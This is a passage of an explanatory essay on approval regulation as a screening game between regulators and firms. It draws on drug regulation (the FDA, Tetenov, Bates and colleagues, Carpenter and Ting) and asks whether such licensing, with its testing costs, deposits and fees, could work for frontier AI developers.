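# Approval Regulation as a Screening Game, and Whether It Fits Frontier AI Developers

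## What approval regulation is and why it can be modelled as a game

Under approval regulation, a firm may not release a product until a government regulator has examined the results of required tests and given permission. Prescription drugs are the standard case. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market a new medicine, and the European Medicines Agency and dozens of other regulators do the same elsewhere. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft in a similar way. Since 2017, scholars, legislators and company heads have proposed approval regulation for artificial intelligence. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of it since the early 2000s. These models treat it as a game between the regulator and the firm, meaning that each side's best move depends on what it expects the other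 to do.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by two features that must occur together. The regulator requires the firm to test its product before some further step, such as release, and can veto that step based on the test data. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, also wrote several of the models analyzed in later sections.

Many familiar rules have only one of the two features, or neither. A registration rule requires a developer to tell the government about itself and its product, but gives the government no say over release. Under the broader disclosure duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers of very large AI models had to report certain test results, but release did not depend on them. Even if an audit finds serious faults, the firm can keep selling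 unless another rule stops it. With a bare entry barrier, such as a cap on taxi licences, a city keeps drivers off the road but learns nothing about how they drive. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to approval regulation, since it requires an assessment before deployment that a high-risk system conforms to set standards, but Carpenter and Ezell class this too as a control on entry, distinct from approval regulation.

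They treat the combination as distinct because it changes how firms test. The regulator needs the test results to decide, so it has reason to check how the firm runs its tests. The firm needs approval, so it has reason to run them as the regulator wishes. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, since the regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the decision. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes AI licensing modelled on aircraft certification, uses a slightly wider definition, under which the law may also forbid a firm to develop a product without approval.

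### The drug case

A company that has found a promising molecule first tests it on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must obtain Investigational New Drug status from the FDA, so the agency knows about the human trials from the start and learns the results at about the same time as the company, though in less detail. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials give the drug to a modest number of patients. Phase III trials are large and expensive, and measure safety and benefit well enough to support an approval decision.

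The company then files a new drug application. *Dangerous Times* (Kapczynski, 2018) cites one that ran to 417,000 printed pages for one use of one drug. FDA reviewers may rerun the company's analyses, ask for more data and examine the records of individual trials. By law, the company must provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug is safe and effective for the particular use on its label, and the agency approves or refuses it for that use. After approval, the agency can order further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market, but it has less power over the company by then. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) says the agency's power peaks before the drug goes on sale, when the company still needs its approval.

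Congress built this system in stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a chemical used as antifreeze. The company had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. More than a hundred people died, and the next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to object, after which the drug became lawful to sell, an arrangement called deemed approval. Thalidomide, a remedy for morning sickness, then caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, while an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up its approval in the United States. According to Kapczynski, reformers argued that the public could not keep relying on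 the heroism of individual reviewers. The 1962 amendments extended the period for refusal to 180 days and required proof of effectiveness as well as safety.

### What the firm knows, and what the regulator can infer

The regulator has work to do mainly because it knows less than the firm and has different interests. The firm has worked with the product for years, so it has a better idea of its quality. It also profits from approval, while much of the harm from a bad product falls on other people. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the firm's information advantage is limited in the standard models, where the firm starts with a more precise belief about the product but both sides then see the same experiments. Real firms sometimes have a larger advantage, such as access to trial records that the regulator never sees.

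Suppose two companies have each developed a painkiller, which may be good or bad. Based on its laboratory work, the first company estimates a 60% chance that its drug is good, and the second estimates 20%. This private information is the company's type, "high" for the first and "low" for the second. The regulator cannot tell which company is which. If the two types are equally common, it starts with a 40% estimate for either drug, which is called its prior.

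Now suppose a trial that a good drug passes 90% of the time and a bad drug 20% of the time. The second figure is the false-pass rate. If a drug from an unknown company passes, the regulator revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The result, 75%, is the posterior. Had the drug failed, the posterior would have been about 8%.

Whether 75% is enough depends on the stakes. If a good drug brings the public 1 unit of benefit and a bad one 2 units of harm, approving a drug with probability p of being good has more expected benefit than harm when p > 2(1 − p), which means p must be above two thirds. This is the regulator's approval threshold. In general, it equals the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit, so it rises as the possible harm grows. The regulator in the example refuses an untested drug and approves one that has passed.

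Suppose the company earns 0.5 from a good drug and loses only 0.1 on a bad one, because early sales cover most of the damages it later pays. It then expects to profit from launching if the probability that the drug is good is above 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. Without a regulator, both companies would launch without a trial, including the one that thinks its drug is probably bad. The company's and the regulator's interests conflict only when the probability is between 17% and 67%, where the company wants to launch and the regulator does not want it to.

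Errors remain even when everyone follows the rule. Out of a hundred such drugs, 40 are good and 60 bad; 36 of the good ones pass the trial, and so do 12 of the bad ones. Approving those 12 is a Type I error, in which the regulator approves a product it should have refused. Rejecting the other 4 good drugs is a Type II error, a term that also covers delay in approving good drugs. A stricter trial would reduce Type I errors and usually increase Type II errors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute is an advocacy group hostile to the FDA. Its *FDA's Bad Medicine* argues both that the agency has approved drugs that later proved to have serious side effects and that it has failed to approve useful ones. These charges are consistent, since an imperfect test can produce both types of error.

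Approval becomes a game when companies anticipate the regulator's rule. The high type has a 62% chance of passing the trial and the low type 34%. If the company must pay for the trial, there may be a cost at which the high type finds it worth running and the low type does not. The low type then stays away, and the regulator can start from a 60% chance that an applicant's drug works, instead of 40%. This is screening, in which the side that lacks information sets terms that lead the other side to sort itself. An insurer does it by offering a cheaper policy with a large excess, which careful drivers tend to choose. In signalling, the informed side moves first in order to be believed. The high type might run a second, larger trial that no rule requires, because a company with a doubtful drug would be afraid to copy it. Both occur in practice, but approval regulation is mainly screening because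 the regulator writes the rules of the test.

Refusals are therefore a poor measure of a regulator's strength. In the example, the low type never applies, so the regulator never has to refuse it. An agency that approves nearly every application may be doing so with little scrutiny, or it may have deterred weak applicants from applying.

### Information-forcing rules

Contract law offers a related idea. When a contract leaves a gap, a court fills it with a default rule, and the obvious choice is the term most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1990 that a court may sometimes do better with a "penalty default", a term that one party dislikes. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman 2013) explains that the threat of this term should induce parties to reveal information, to each other or to the court, by writing a different term into the contract. The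 usual example is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with a broken shaft. The court denied the mill owners their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. A mill owner who knows this rule and has much to lose will tell the carrier about the possible losses before handing over the shaft. Boardman adds that leading scholars have disagreed since 1990 about which existing rules, if any, work this way.

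A requirement of approval before sale works in a similar way. By default nobody may sell the new drug, and the company produces data to escape that default. The similarity is loose, because the mill owner already knows what a stopped mill costs him and only has to disclose it, while the drug company often does not know whether its drug works and has to spend years finding out. An information-forcing rule in the wide sense gives the better-informed party a reason to produce knowledge as well as to reveal it.

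Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor, applied this way of thinking to the FDA in 2007, and Kapczynski builds on her work. In Kapczynski's view, the agency's core function is to generate and validate information about medicines. She argues that a patent lets a company profit from evidence that its drug works, so the company has reason to pay for such evidence and equally strong reason to avoid evidence that the drug is harmful or useless. Rivals gain something from bad news about the drug, but each would rather let another rival pay for the study. An unregulated market will therefore produce too little negative evidence, and the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market corrects this shortfall.

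Kapczynski compares her justification with two older ones, that the FDA protects people from dangerous choices and that it certifies quality for buyers who cannot judge it. She tests all three against an American rule that lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has never reviewed, but bars the manufacturer from advertising it for those uses. The rule makes little sense as protection, because the patient runs the same risk either way. It is quite sensible as a way to obtain trials, because the manufacturer can design and pay for a trial and an individual doctor cannot.

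The legal scholar Richard Epstein objects that evaluating evidence does not require a power to ban, since trade associations and nonprofit bodies could certify drugs in competition with the FDA. Kapczynski replies that outside certifiers see only what companies let them see. Her best figures come from a 2008 comparison of antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 registered studies positive, while 48 of the 51 studies published in medical journals appeared positive. A law requiring companies to publish every trial would narrow that gap without a power to ban, though outsiders would still have no right to demand further data.

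The painkiller Vioxx offers more direct, though mixed, evidence about the veto. Scientists at Merck, the manufacturer, raised the possibility of heart risks early on, but none of the studies required for the drug's first approval was designed to measure them. Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004. The decisive evidence came from new trials that Merck had to run to get approval for a new use. The need for approval did force Merck to produce the information, but only the second time.

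### The proposal for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, dates calls for an "FDA for AI" from 2017, when Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms" compared algorithms that are hard to inspect with complex drugs. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke licences when necessary. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime for large-scale deployment. That summer, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying the most capable models, and in September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework. In December, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop published a detailed study of the FDA for the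 Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Dunlop told Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, that the FDA's approach attracted them because developers would have to prove safety, whereas existing arrangements left the regulator to find the danger. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed licensing as a recipe for "technological stagnation", and Carpenter and Ezell themselves doubt that the conditions for it yet exist.

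Whether the screening models apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends mainly on three assumptions. Testing must be costly, because the low type has no reason to stay away if testing is free. The veto must be credible, meaning that the firm expects the regulator to use it when the evidence is weak. Otherwise the firm will apply however weak its evidence is. The tests must also be informative. If the false-pass rate in the painkiller example rises from 20% to 50%, the posterior after a pass drops from 75% to about 55%, below the regulator's threshold. The regulator must then either refuse even the drugs that pass or approve 30 bad drugs for every hundred tested.

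## How the cost of testing keeps weak products from being submitted

In the painkiller example, the price of the trial decides whether the low type stays away. With the pass rates and payoffs of that example, and leaving aside the price of the trial, the low type can expect to gain

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.074

by applying. The same calculation gives 0.262 for the high type. Any trial that costs between 0.074 and 0.262 separates the two companies. If the trial is cheaper, both apply. If it is dearer, neither does, and patients lose the high type's drug too.

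In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, the economist Aleksey Tetenov (2016) reduced this sorting to one ratio, the cost of the test divided by the firm's gain from approval.

### The condition a ≤ c/b

Suppose a firm knows that the regulator ought to refuse its product. The required test costs the firm c, whatever the result. Approval is worth b to it, and the product passes with probability a, the false-pass rate. On average the firm makes a × b − c by applying, so it stays out when

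a × b ≤ c, or a ≤ c/b.

With a $50 million test and a $1 billion prize, the bound on the false-pass rate is 5%. At that rate, a firm that knows its product is bad pays $50 million for a 5% chance of $1 billion and breaks even on average. At 10%, it makes an average profit of $50 million. Doubling the prize halves the bound, so a test strict enough for an ordinary product can be too lax for a very profitable one.

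The cost of testing deters a firm only if the firm pays it before learning the result and could have avoided it by not seeking approval. The firm must also believe that the regulator will apply the announced rule, because it compares a with c/b before any data exist. Tetenov therefore assumes that the regulator commits to the rule. He also assumes that both sides know c and b, and that the data are genuine.

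Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, describes such a test as a deterrent meant to make firms act on what they already know about their products.

The condition also bears on an old complaint that nobody can say why the usual cut-off in statistical testing is 5%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) reviews the standard attempts to justify it. To arrive at 5% by weighing the two types of error against each other, a regulator must regard any Type I error as 19 times worse than any Type II error. If it also takes the size of each error into account, the factor rises to 102. A regulator that weighs both errors equally should approve any product that looks even slightly better than the status quo in the trial, which gives a product with no effect a 50% chance of passing.

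In those accounts, products arrive whatever the rule, so the worst case is that all of them are bad, and a regulator planning for it should never approve anything. In Tetenov's model, firms choose whether to apply. When a ≤ c/b, firms with bad products stay away, so the worst outcome for the regulator is no change, and it can still approve good products. Tetenov shows that, if better products tend to produce better results, the regulator should set the false-pass rate of a product with zero net value at exactly c/b. A stricter test would fail more good products without deterring any more bad ones, and a looser test would make some bad products worth submitting.

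Tetenov defends planning for the worst case by arguing that the supply of bad proposals is almost unlimited. Anyone can think up thousands of school reforms that do not work, and people would test them if testing paid on average. He adds that a regulator cannot easily check this, because the people its rule deters never appear in its records. A regulator with a definite prior about the pool of possible applicants would choose a looser test. Some firms with slightly bad products would then apply, and some of those would pass, but every good product would have a better chance of passing. The more pessimistic the regulator's prior, the closer its best rule comes to c/b.

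For drugs, Tetenov puts the average cost of Phase III trials at $119.2 million and the gain from approval at $802 million, which gives a bound of 14.9%. The second figure is average research spending per approved drug, which he uses in place of profit because an earlier study found the two roughly equal. Drugs in the top tenth sell 5.5 times as much as the average, and for them the bound falls to 2.7%. He had no cost and profit figures for individual drugs. He also used the profits of approved drugs in general, most of which presumably work, but the condition concerns the profit from a drug that does not work. If doctors and insurers lose interest in a useless drug, the true bound is higher than his.

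A regulator that cannot change its test level can change c, the cost of testing, or b, the reward for approval. Tetenov reads the Orphan Drug Act, the American law on medicines for rare diseases, this way. The Act tried to lower the cost of developing such drugs and raise the reward, so that firms with good drugs for small markets would find a trial worth running.

### Profit licences and e-values

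A regulator often does not know b, the value of approval to the company. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example of why this matters. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80%. If approval brings $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying, so it does not apply and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average and applies. With twenty ineffective drugs for each effective one, 56% of approvals would then go to ineffective drugs. Lowering the false-pass rate to 0.5% would make applying with an ineffective drug unprofitable again.

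They propose that the regulator publish a menu of licences. Each licence caps the company's profit from the drug at an amount that depends on the trial result. The company picks a licence, pays C for the trial, and may then earn up to the cap for its result. The regulator puts a licence on the menu only if a company with an ineffective drug would receive no more than C from it on average.

Dividing the value of such a licence by C gives an e-value, a non-negative score computed from data that averages at most 1 when the claim under test is false. Here the claim is that the drug works. A licence worth 20 × C on a result that ineffective drugs reach 5% of the time, and nothing otherwise, qualifies because 0.05 × 20 = 1. So does a graded licence worth 10 × C on that result and 2.5 × C on a weaker result that a further 20% of ineffective drugs reach, since 0.05 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. The e-value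 is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the drug is effective, which makes no profit on average if the drug is ineffective. A high e-value is therefore strong evidence that the drug works, and an ineffective drug has at most a 5% chance of scoring 20 or more.

A licence that gives a company with an ineffective drug at most C on average becomes an e-value when divided by C, and any e-value multiplied by C gives a safe licence. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls a testing scheme with this property incentive-compatible, because it discourages a firm that knows its drug is a placebo from running the trial.

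Bates and colleagues prove that a menu protects the regulator in the worst case if and only if every licence on it meets this condition. They also show that the regulator's best choice is to offer every such licence, at least when the public's benefit from a good drug rises in proportion to its sales. A company that knows its drug works and expects a market worth R then picks an all-or-nothing licence, which lets it earn R if the result passes a test with a false-pass rate of C/R, and nothing otherwise. This rate is Tetenov's ratio, but here the company works it out, so the regulator never has to learn the size of the market. If the trial costs $10 million, a company expecting a $100 million market chooses a test with a 10% false-pass rate, and one expecting $1 billion chooses 1%.

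No drug regulator works like this, and the FDA does not cap profits. The nearest equivalent is to limit how widely a firm may sell. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to evidence that builds up over time. The regulator can promise sums in stages, each due when the evidence score first reaches a given level, provided that the sums, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the cost of the trial. With a $50 million trial, a firm might earn $500 million once the score reaches 20 and another $2.5 billion at 100, since 500/20 + 2,500/100 = 50. Under this rule, an ineffective product cannot make money on average, whenever the firm exits.

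Menus also have to work when firms misdescribe their products. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a firm that states in advance how large an effect it expects and how noisy its data will be. Under the standard likelihood-ratio formula, which scores a result by how much better the claimed effect explains it than no effect does, every firm with a working product gains by exaggerating the effect. A firm with a worthless product can profit by understating the noise. If it claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 when the true standard deviation is 1, the formula returns about $1.55 on average for every dollar spent on the trial. Ramdas constructs menus under which honest reporting earns the firm the most, but only for experiments that the regulator can verify. He doubts that any contract can deal with manipulated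 data.

### Drug standards under the condition

To see whether a placebo would be worth submitting, Bates and colleagues simplify FDA practice into three standards and assume that Phase III costs $50 million. They chose a figure near the low end of published estimates because a company knowingly testing a placebo would run small, cheap trials. A negative amount in the table is the company's average loss from testing a placebo.

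| Simplified standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial, at the stricter 1% level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

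The break-even prize is $80 billion under the first standard, $10 billion under the second and about $1 billion under the third. The third is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Others have weighed the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of refusing good ones and called for cut-offs between 1% and 30%, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this calculation treats the supply of drugs as fixed, although a looser standard would bring in more bad candidates.

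Their results are more pessimistic than Tetenov's because they considered extreme cases, with an unusually cheap trial and prizes of up to $100 billion. Estimates of the cost of a Phase III trial range from a median of $20 million in one study to an average of $255 million in another. At $255 million, the third standard would deter companies from seeking approval for placebos worth up to about $5 billion. The table also leaves out lawsuits, insurers who refuse to pay for a drug with thin evidence, and damage to the company's reputation, all of which reduce the prize for a placebo. For ordinary drugs, the two-trial standard almost certainly deters placebos, since the prize would have to be many times larger for submitting one to be profitable.

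### Applicants who are unsure, cautious or free to choose the trial

Companies rarely know that their drug is useless. Let q be the probability a company gives to its drug being bad, and p the chance that a good drug passes. The company expects to pass with probability q × a + (1 − q) × p, and applies when this exceeds c/b. Take the $10 million trial with a $100 million prize again, where a is 5%, p is 80% and c/b is 10%. The condition holds comfortably, but the company still applies unless it is more than about 93% sure that its drug is bad. If a drug from a company at that margin passes, the chance that it works is only 53%, which is below the two-thirds threshold in the painkiller example.

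Tetenov's result for unsure firms is more reassuring. If the trial measures net value directly, and a few technical conditions hold, a firm does not submit a product that would do harm on average, given the firm's own beliefs. This is because more harmful products do worse in the trial, so a seriously harmful one passes much less often than a useless one. The result gives no such reassurance when the test measures something other than the harm the regulator fears.

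Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show how a regulator can draw inferences about a drug from a company's decision to run a trial, when the company has a private prior about the drug. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends this to companies that dislike risk. The fact that a company applied puts an upper limit on the probability it gave to its product being bad, which in turn limits the share of approvals that are mistakes. A company that dislikes risk will only pay for a trial if it expects a profit, so any rule that deters a risk-neutral company with a weak product also deters a cautious one. Some cautious companies with good products will stay away too. Neither result covers a firm that will go bankrupt unless it releases a product. Such a firm has little to lose, so it may apply when a solvent firm would not.

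In the simplest model, every trial has the same size. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the firm choose how many patients to enrol. A firm with an ineffective product always picks the smallest trial the rules permit, so the regulator's minimum size determines how much that firm must spend to seek approval. The critical p-value cut-off is the one at which a firm would break even if its product were exactly as good as existing ones. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the product were no better than what exists, and a lower cut-off means a stricter test.) At or below the critical cut-off, firms submit no ineffective products, so a still stricter test prevents no more errors and only deters firms whose effective products would earn small revenues.

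Using public cost and revenue figures, they find that 5% is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its class. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion, the critical cut-off is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% rule loses effective drugs for no benefit. They also warn that loosening the rule can raise the failure rate among applicants, because it attracts products that are only slightly better than existing ones. A regulator looking only at that rate might wrongly conclude that it was missing more good drugs.

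Their cut-offs are high partly because they count research and development, a median of about $650 million for a cancer drug, as a cost the firm can avoid. This is correct for a firm deciding whether to start a project. But a firm with a failed candidate on the shelf has already spent the research money and has only the trial left to pay for. Bates and colleagues worry about this second kind of firm, and point to a seemingly endless stock of abandoned drug candidates.

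### The condition applied to frontier AI

For a frontier model, c is what the developer must spend on the required evaluations, outside audits and safety staff beyond what it would have spent anyway. The prize b is what it gains by releasing the model as it stands, compared with selling its older models or releasing a repaired version later. Carpenter and Ezell note that in standard models of approval regulation, the regulator knows what the test costs. Frontier developers disclose their testing inconsistently and may not document all of it, so a regulator would first have to find out c.

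As an illustration only, with round figures that come from no company's accounts, let c be $10 million and b be $5 billion. Then

a ≤ 10 / 5,000 = 0.2%.

If evaluations cost $10 million and the prize for passing is $5 billion, an unfit model must pass no more than once in 500 attempts for the cost to deter its developer. At a false-pass rate of 5%, the developer would pay $10 million for a chance worth $250 million. The evaluations would have to cost $250 million to deter it, or $1 billion if the false-pass rate matched the painkiller trial's 20%. The highest false-pass rate that still deters the developer also depends on the prize. Spending $100 million on evaluations would raise that limit to 2%, but a prize of $20 billion would lower it to 0.5%.

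A bound of 0.2% would not be unusual for drugs. Two independent trials reduce a placebo's chance of passing both to 0.0625%, and the regulator can trust that figure because patients are assigned to treatment at random. AI evaluations have no such built-in error rate. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for and have established probability models for them, whereas it is unclear whether anyone can attach probabilities to the harms of AI. A regulator could try to measure the false-pass rate directly, but it would need to test about 1,500 unfit models, with none passing, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.2%. Far fewer frontier models exist.

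The cost of training, however large, does not discourage a developer from submitting a weak model, because the developer has already spent the money and cannot recover it by withholding the model. Training costs could screen out weak models only at an earlier stage. A developer that expected its next model to fail the test would not train it, just as the firm in Hossain and colleagues' model may never start developing its drug. But a developer usually learns what a model can do by training it, so it would usually not know beforehand that the model was unfit. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. The licensing decision would then come before the developer paid for training, but the regulator would have no model to test.

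One of Tetenov's premises fits AI less well than drugs. Planning for the worst case made sense because bad proposals cost almost nothing to invent, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A regulator that deals with a handful of developers, most of whom believe their models are fit for release, has some reason to accept a looser bound, as the regulator with a definite prior does in Tetenov's model.

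Modified versions of a model are much cheaper to produce than the original. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) shows that the right correction for testing many claims at once depends on research costs. If all the costs are fixed, the regulator should divide the allowed error rate by the number of claims. If costs rise in proportion to the claims, it need not correct at all. Suppose a developer pays once for $10 million of evaluations and uses them to seek approval for ten versions of a model, each with a separate market worth $1 billion. The regulator should cap the error rate at 0.1% for each version, compared with 1% if there were only one. Repeated attempts with the same version cause a similar problem when a later attempt costs less than the first.

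### Why delay is a poor substitute for cost

A developer may mind the wait for a decision more than the bill for evaluations. Suppose the model in the illustration would earn its $5 billion evenly over 20 months, until a successor replaces it. Each month of review then costs $250 million in sales, and a two-month review costs $500 million, fifty times as much as the evaluations. It is tempting to add this sum, d, to c, but the developer loses those sales only if the regulator approves the model in the end, because a refused model would have earned nothing anyway. Delay therefore comes off the prize. The developer with an unfit model expects a × (b − d) − c, and stays out when

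a ≤ c/(b − d) = 10 / 4,500 = 0.22%.

A two-month delay thus raises the bound from 0.2% to 0.22%. To raise it to 5%, the review would have to last more than 19 of the 20 months.

The cost of delay falls mostly on good products. A two-month wait costs an average of $450 million for a model with a 90% chance of passing and $25 million for one with a 5% chance. The developer loses this money only if the model is approved, so delay does not help separate strong models from weak ones.

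Some costs of waiting belong in c because the developer bears them whatever the decision. It may have to keep a launch team idle, hold reserved computing capacity, or put off a fallback product while it waits. A rule that froze all of a developer's releases during a review would raise these costs and so screen much better, but it would seriously harm users of the developer's other products. If the law treats a regulator's missed deadline as approval, an unfit model could also be approved simply because the review was slow.

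### Fees, deposits and small developers

If evaluations cost too little to deter developers with weak models, the regulator could add a nonrefundable fee F, which changes the condition to a ≤ (c + F)/b. In the illustration, a test with a 5% false-pass rate would need a fee of $240 million. A developer with a sound model would pay the same fee, which is large but less than the average loss from a two-month review.

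A deposit is more precise. The developer pays in D, gets it back if the model passes, and forfeits it otherwise. An unfit model then brings its developer a × b − (1 − a) × D − c on average, and the condition becomes

a ≤ (c + D)/(b + D).

If an unfit model has a 5% chance of passing, the deposit must be about $253 million to deter its developer from submitting it. That developer would lose about $240 million on average, while a developer whose model has a 90% chance of passing would lose about $25 million, a tenth of what the fee would cost. Unlike delay, the deposit costs a developer most when its model is likely to fail.

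These sums deter only a developer that is certain its model is unfit. If sound models pass 90% of the time, a developer that thinks its model is 80% likely to be unfit has a 22% chance of passing, and the deposit would have to be about $1.4 billion to deter it. With a deposit that large, a developer whose model is probably sound would also face a serious loss whenever the test wrongly failed the model.

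A bond that the developer forfeits only if the model does harm after release needs to be much larger, because the developer of an unfit model loses it only if the model first passes and the harm is then discovered. If half of such harms are discovered, the bond in the illustration would have to be $9.6 billion, nearly twice the prize. Such a bond is a form of liability, and its deterrent effect depends on how likely anyone is to trace the harm to the model.

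A small developer might expect to earn $100 million from release and face the same $10 million evaluation. Any false-pass rate below 10% would deter it from submitting a weak model, so a test with a 5% rate needs no added fee. A flat fee of $240 million would shut the developer out even if its model were certain to pass. The regulator should therefore tie any fee to the prize by charging a × b − c, the false-pass rate times the prize minus the cost of the test, which here means no fee. The regulator could even pay half of the $10 million, and submitting a weak model would still only break even. Chugg and colleagues describe recent work by Artola Velasco and others in which the regulator pays part of the cost of experiments. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organizations to have fewer resources for rigorous compliance and reporting, so a uniform evaluation requirement burdens them even without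 a fee.

To tie a charge to the prize, the regulator must know b, and every developer would claim that its model was worth little. The menu in Bates and colleagues' paper suggests a way around this. The developer names a cap on its earnings from the model and pays a charge based on that cap, so naming too low a figure limits its own sales. This is hard to enforce because a developer may release a model to attract investors or keep users away from a rival, and a cap on sales does not limit those gains.

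If a developer could recover its deposit by withdrawing after a bad evaluation, submitting an unfit model would cost it only the evaluation, and the deposit would deter no one. The regulator would therefore have to keep the deposit whenever a developer withdrew after testing had begun. But a developer that withdraws its model after a worrying result is doing what the regulator wants, and the threat of losing the deposit would give it a reason to continue in the hope of passing by luck.

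## The Carpenter-Ting game step by step

A firm that sees a worrying test result can withdraw, test again or apply for approval anyway. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, built a game around this choice. In the models of the previous section, the firm pays for a trial and the regulator applies a rule that it announced beforehand. Here the firm makes a new decision after each result, and the regulator judges each application when it arrives, without announcing a rule in advance. In *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, an early draft of the same work, Carpenter and Ting (2004) wrote that they knew of no previous model in which a firm planned its research with the regulator's response in mind.

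### The product, the tests and the bar

A product has a quality x, a number between 0 and 1 that neither side knows for certain. The firm earns x if the regulator approves the product and nothing if the regulator refuses it or the firm withdraws it. The regulator gains x − k from approving and nothing from refusing, so it wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above k. The firm has a lower standard, since it earns something from any approved product. This difference in standards might reflect a legislature's fear of a safety disaster.

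Both sides' beliefs about x follow a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Its two parameters, θ and n, act like a record of n past tests with θ passes. The expected quality is θ/n, which is also the chance of passing the next test. A pass raises both θ and n by one, while a failure raises only n. The firm's type is its starting θ, which is m for the high type and m − 1 for the low type. The regulator knows m and n but not the firm's type, only that a fraction p of firms are high types.

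The firm may run up to two tests. Each costs it ce and results in a pass or a failure that both the firm and the regulator see. The firm may apply for approval at any stage, and applying costs it cs whatever the regulator decides.

Take m = 2, n = 6, k = 0.35 and p = 0.2, with ce = 0.004 and cs = 0.15. Carpenter and Ting require the low type to be above 1. This example sets it to exactly 1 to keep the fractions small, and their formulas still hold. Expected quality then depends on the type and the test record as follows.

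| Test record | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| One pass | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| One failure | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Two passes | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| One pass and one failure | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Two failures | 0.250 | 0.125 |

To clear a bar of k = 0.35, a high type needs one pass, even if it has also failed once, and a low type needs two. Carpenter and Ting restrict k to the range where this holds, here between 0.333 and 0.375. They also cap the costs, here at about 0.005 for a test and 0.25 for an application, so that cost alone never keeps a low type from testing or applying.

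The regulator refuses any product without a pass and approves any product with two. Firms know this, so a firm with no pass never applies. The difficult cases are products with exactly one pass, which the regulator would approve from a high-type firm and refuse from a low-type firm.

### Why the regulator refuses at random

High types are a fifth of all firms, but they pass the first test twice as often as low types, so they make up a third of the firms that pass. The average quality of products with one pass is therefore 0.333, just under the bar. The firms that pass can't all apply in equilibrium, because the regulator would refuse them all. Nor can only the high types apply, because the regulator would then approve every application and the low types would apply too.

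In the stable outcome, low types sometimes apply and the regulator sometimes refuses. Low types apply just often enough to bring the average quality of applications to exactly 0.35, where the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing. The regulator refuses just often enough that a low type does equally well by applying now or testing again. The regulator doesn't have to decide at random, as long as firms cannot predict how it will decide a borderline case.

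The regulator cannot do better by promising to be strict, because it cannot bind itself to that promise in this game. The mixture also depends on the share of weak firms. If high types were at least 29% of firms instead of 20%, products with one pass would average 0.35 or more, and the regulator would approve them all.

### The early-submission equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the early-submission equilibrium, a high type applies as soon as it passes the first test. A low type that passes applies with probability

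p × m × (m + 1 − k(n + 1)) / [(1 − p) × (m − 1) × (k(n + 1) − m)] = 0.22 / 0.36 = 0.61

and otherwise tests again. The regulator refuses an application after one pass with probability

(n − m + 1)/(n + 2) + ((n + 1)/m) × ce − ((n + 1 − m)/m) × cs = 0.625 + 0.014 − 0.375 = 0.26.

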